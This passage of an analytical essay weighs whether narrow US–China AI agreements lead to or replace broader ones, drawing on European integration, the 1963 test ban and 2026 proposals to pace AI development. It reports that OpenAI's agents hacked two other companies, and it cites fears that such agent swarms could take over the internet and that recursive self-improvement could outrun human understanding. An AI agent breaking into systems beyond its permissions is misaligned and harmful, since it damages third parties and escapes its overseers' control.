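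The Space Station is stronger evidence of a real effect, because Rogozin publicly threatened the partnership during both crises and Russia still stayed. NASA's decision in 2014 is also useful evidence, because within a single dispute with a single partner, the agency kept the one project that it could not easily leave.

The other three features probably have smaller effects. Low publicity makes a project less useful for a public protest, but can backfire if hostile lawmakers discover it later. Specialists may want to continue, as American weapons scientists did in the 1990s, but they can't overrule the politicians who fund them. A fixed schedule mainly protects against neglect. If the Geneva meeting had ended with a date for the next one, a government would at least have had to decide to cancel it.

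Negotiators could fairly quickly give the AI dialogue a yearly meeting and move its daily work from the Treasury to technical staff. Mutual dependence would be much harder to arrange, because each government is trying to reduce its reliance on the other. Even in space, American dependence on Russia has weakened. American companies have carried NASA's astronauts since 2020, and in 2022 an American cargo ship raised the station's orbit without Russian engines.

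## Whether narrow agreements lead to broader ones or replace them

A narrow agreement that survives every dispute between Washington and Beijing could still be a mistake if it took the place of a more important one. It could also be worth more than it seems if it helped bring about later limits that neither government would accept in 2026. People who agree on what an incident channel does can still disagree on whether it is worth having, because they have different expectations about how it would affect later negotiations.

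### How one agreement could lead to another

The hopeful view has four premises:

1. Carrying out a narrow agreement gives two governments something they lacked, such as trust, tested procedures or officials who know each other.
2. They can use the same things in a larger agreement.
3. Somebody then has a reason to push for the larger one.
4. Leaders go along with it.

The political scientist Ernst Haas, Peter Haas's father, gave the classic account of this process, which he called spillover. *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) is about six West European countries that put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952. Railways charged more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal, so the common market in coal soon needed common rules on freight rates. Businesses and trade unions started lobbying the new authority, and some that had opposed it came to want further integration.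 In 1957 the six countries agreed on a common market for nearly everything. Haas thought spillover happened when people with something at stake demanded further integration, whereas Mitrany's functionalism had relied on experts.

The fourth premise failed in 1965, when President de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the community's meetings for seven months. Haas later admitted that he had not allowed for a leader like de Gaulle. The six countries were also allies, unlike the United States and China.

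An AI incident channel could lead to further cooperation in a similar way. Duty officers need a shared definition of an incident, which is easier to apply if both countries run comparable tests, and a government that relies on a rival's test results will want to check them. But none of this requires anyone to build AI more slowly. The coal market could not work properly without rules for railways, whereas two governments can warn each other about accidents while developing AI as fast as they can.

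Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) focuses its explanation more on people than on institutions. It traces how Soviet scientists and doctors met Western colleagues through Pugwash and similar groups and took arguments for restraint back to Moscow. Getting a Soviet leader's attention was hard, but anyone who managed it could change policy quickly. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had Gorbachev's attention, and he helped bring American seismologists to the Soviet test site during an 18-month Soviet testing pause. Power in China is also concentrated at the top, so a few well-connected scientists in Track II talks might matter a great deal. But the United States kept testing throughout the Soviet pause, and Gorbachev may have listened to Velikhov because he already wanted to spend less on weapons.

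Some people hope the AI dialogue will lead to broader cooperation. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wanted the two governments to use it to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. Even Bessent told his New York audience in November that as AI advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management", The Straits Times reported.

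### How a small agreement could get in the way

The objection that narrow agreements replace broader ones assumes that leaders accept agreements that require sacrifices only under pressure, and that this pressure comes mostly from harm people can see. A narrow agreement may remove the visible harm, or let leaders show that they have done something. The pressure then falls and the broader agreement never comes. This counts against the narrow agreement only if the broader one would have been possible had the pressure lasted. Critics often take this for granted, but it is the hardest premise to establish.

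A third view is that governments should judge an agreement by its direct effects, because nobody can predict how it will affect later talks and its direct effects are much easier to estimate.

One inequality can express all three views. Let *n* be the direct value of the narrow agreement, *B* the value of the broad one, and *q* the change that signing the narrow one makes to the chance of getting the broad one. Signing is worthwhile if

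*n* + *qB* > 0

Believers in spillover think a narrow agreement makes a broad one more likely, believers in substitution think it makes a broad one less likely, and the third view is that it has no effect. Suppose the narrow agreement is worth 1 and the broad one 50. Signing the narrow agreement is then a mistake only if it makes the broad one more than 2 percentage points less likely. That is a small change, so someone who thinks the broad agreement matters enormously has good reason to worry about side effects. But if the broad agreement had only a 1 percent chance already, signing the narrow one cannot lower that chance by 2 points.

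### What followed the test ban of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty gives some support to each view. By early 1963, talks on a complete ban had stalled over how many inspections Moscow would accept. A ban that excluded underground tests avoided the problem, because each side could detect tests in the air, in space and under water from outside the other's territory. In 1959 Eisenhower had suggested a ban on tests in the atmosphere, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain had offered a partial ban, but Khrushchev refused both times. He accepted in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

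Judged by its direct effects, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was a success and did a lot for public health. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from nuclear tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and later fell to about 0.005. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since both superpowers had just finished very large series of tests. The three nuclear powers that signed never tested in the atmosphere again, though France and China did not sign and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

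The treaty did not slow the arms race. The two superpowers carried out 1,769 nuclear tests in all, about 1,200 of them after the treaty. The United States had averaged about 18 tests a year before it and carried out more than 40 a year for the rest of the decade.

Part of the reason is what Kennedy promised to get the treaty approved. The American military chiefs supported it on condition that the government ran a vigorous programme of underground tests and kept the weapons laboratories strong. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. His promise gave the laboratories a claim to continued testing, which a complete ban would have ended.

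Public pressure also fell. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16 percent did in 1964. Radioactive fallout in milk and in children's teeth had especially frightened people, and underground tests mostly kept it out of sight. The treaty was one cause of the decline, but the Cuban crisis had also passed, and Americans had civil rights and Vietnam to think about.

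The objection that narrow agreements replace broader ones is weak for 1963, because the Senate probably would not have approved a complete test ban anyway. It is more convincing for the late 1960s. By then seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as Washington had once demanded, but few voters were still asking for a ban. No one can know whether more public anger would have overcome opposition from the weapons laboratories and the generals.

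The 1963 test ban did lead to further agreements, though mostly on other subjects. Treaties on outer space, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences followed within nine years. On testing, it took 11 years to agree even to limit the size of underground explosions. In 1991 the treaty's members used its amendment procedure to hold a conference on turning it into a complete ban, which the United States and Britain opposed. Governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, 33 years after the limited one. It has never come into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it.

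Technical work did speed up that last negotiation. From 1976 an international group of seismologists met in Geneva to design and test a worldwide monitoring network. By the time formal talks on a complete ban began in 1994, the group had worked out much of how to monitor one. Diplomats could build on that work and finished in under three years, though the seismologists had not persuaded governments to want a ban.

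### The proposals of 2026 to slow the race

Critics of narrow agreements on AI think the main danger is the speed of the race. They worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, until people no longer understand what they are building. Incident channels and testing standards give a company no reason to delay training its next model. An incident channel carries news of something that has already gone wrong, and a testing standard applies to a model that a company has already trained. A government could forbid a release until the model passes, but Washington and Beijing have discussed only exchanging testing methods.

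Many people inside the companies share the worry. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had hacked two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that the company had paused its own training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading American companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the full text. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

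The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. The companies want someone neutral to confirm that everyone is following the same rules. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, writing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing is likely the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe.

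Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thought the employees' letter was too soft. He objected that its talk of security measures and oversight lets readers "come away feeling like the problem is tractable to normal techniques". This is the substitution objection applied to a single paragraph of the letter. In reply, thezvi argued that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatures.

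Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, set out his own plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that hacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

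His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared at the end of November and deals mainly with American law. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a government that can block dangerous models. He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei welcomed the incident channel with China, but he opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

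Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the wait would not gain much time. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress and favours an early pause. Using its model, the group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a very wide range. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it lasted, it would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the danger to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the driver has to stop the car.

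How much China matters depends heavily on how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead, and that an international slowdown is therefore probably necessary. Amodei's figure is much lower, but even a year or two is longer than the 3-to-12-month lead that CNAS estimated. An American slowdown that long would probably use up the lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held China back.

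Britain has proposed something broader in membership and milder in content. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
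- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham described recursive self-improvement as a dangerous tipping point, but none of the four guardrails limits how fast anyone may approach it. The first guardrail is also difficult to promise. The UK AI Security Institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

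MIRI researchers have proposed the broadest agreement of the four. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a group of countries that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while leaving people free to use existing safe AI.

| Proposal | Narrow or political | Effect on speed |
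|---|---|---|
| **"Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026** | A narrow request, to develop tools, with a political purpose | None until a government uses the tools |
| **Amodei's principles, November 2026** | Testing is fairly narrow. The waiting period and the power to block models are political. | A delay of a few months, by Lifland's estimate |
| **Manchester Compact, November 2026** | Incident reports and outside checks are fairly narrow. Human control is a political principle. | None specified |
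| **Scher and colleagues' treaty, 2025** | Political, though it depends on technical verification | Stops the most dangerous work |

The American government's refusal to slow down is a political decision that President Trump made himself, and it depends on how he weighs the risk of an accident against the risk of losing to China. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, he told reporters that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would itself help with the risks. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global AI regulation while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

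The administration will not accept a general limit on the pace of AI development, but it does accept some safety measures, such as holding back a particular model. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### Whether there is time for anything larger

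Arms control usually took years, and AI is changing in months. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continued, the best public models would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in the year that Britain has to negotiate its compact.

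The table applies METR's rate to the time that earlier agreements took.

| Agreement | Starting point | Time to agree | Growth in task length over the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI incident channel** | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| **Nuclear accident convention** | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months | 2.6 times |
| **Hotline** | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 8 months | 4.7 times |
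| **Limited Test Ban Treaty** | Geneva experts' conference, July 1958 | 5 years | More than 100,000 times |
| **Comprehensive test ban** | The same conference | 38 years | No meaningful figure |

The five-year figure is not a forecast, since the trend may not last that long, and AI that can complete longer software tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. But the world would almost certainly change a great deal during a negotiation as slow as the one that produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

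Supporters of narrow agreements can cite the same table, since the three fastest agreements were all narrow and rivals may not have time to sign anything broader. China Books Review's *Before parity* similarly argues that the two countries can take practical steps even though the conditions for comprehensive governance do not exist. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. If the chance of a broad agreement really is about 1 percent, it makes little sense to refuse a useful narrow one just to keep up the pressure.

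The critics' best answer is that an agreement can be quick to sign and still be inadequate. If the danger comes from the speed of the race, a warning line agreed in two months would not replace a slowdown. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. Trump would have to decide differently, but leaders do change their minds, as Khrushchev did in July 1963 when he accepted the partial test ban he had refused the previous August.

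The work of the Geneva seismologists suggests favoring narrow agreements that develop methods a broader agreement would need. A government that suddenly wanted a slowdown would need ways to check how much computing power a company uses for AI research, and engineers cannot invent and test these in a few weeks. A glossary of AI terms would be of little use to it. The July letter asks for this kind of technical preparation, though Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed it, acknowledged that "maybe we never need to use it".

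The risk that a narrow agreement replaces a broader one would be greatest just after a serious AI accident. The chance of a broad agreement might then rise from 1 percent to 30 percent, so replacing it with a narrow one could do far more damage than at other times. Leaders would be under pressure to announce something within days, and a better hotline would be the easiest option.
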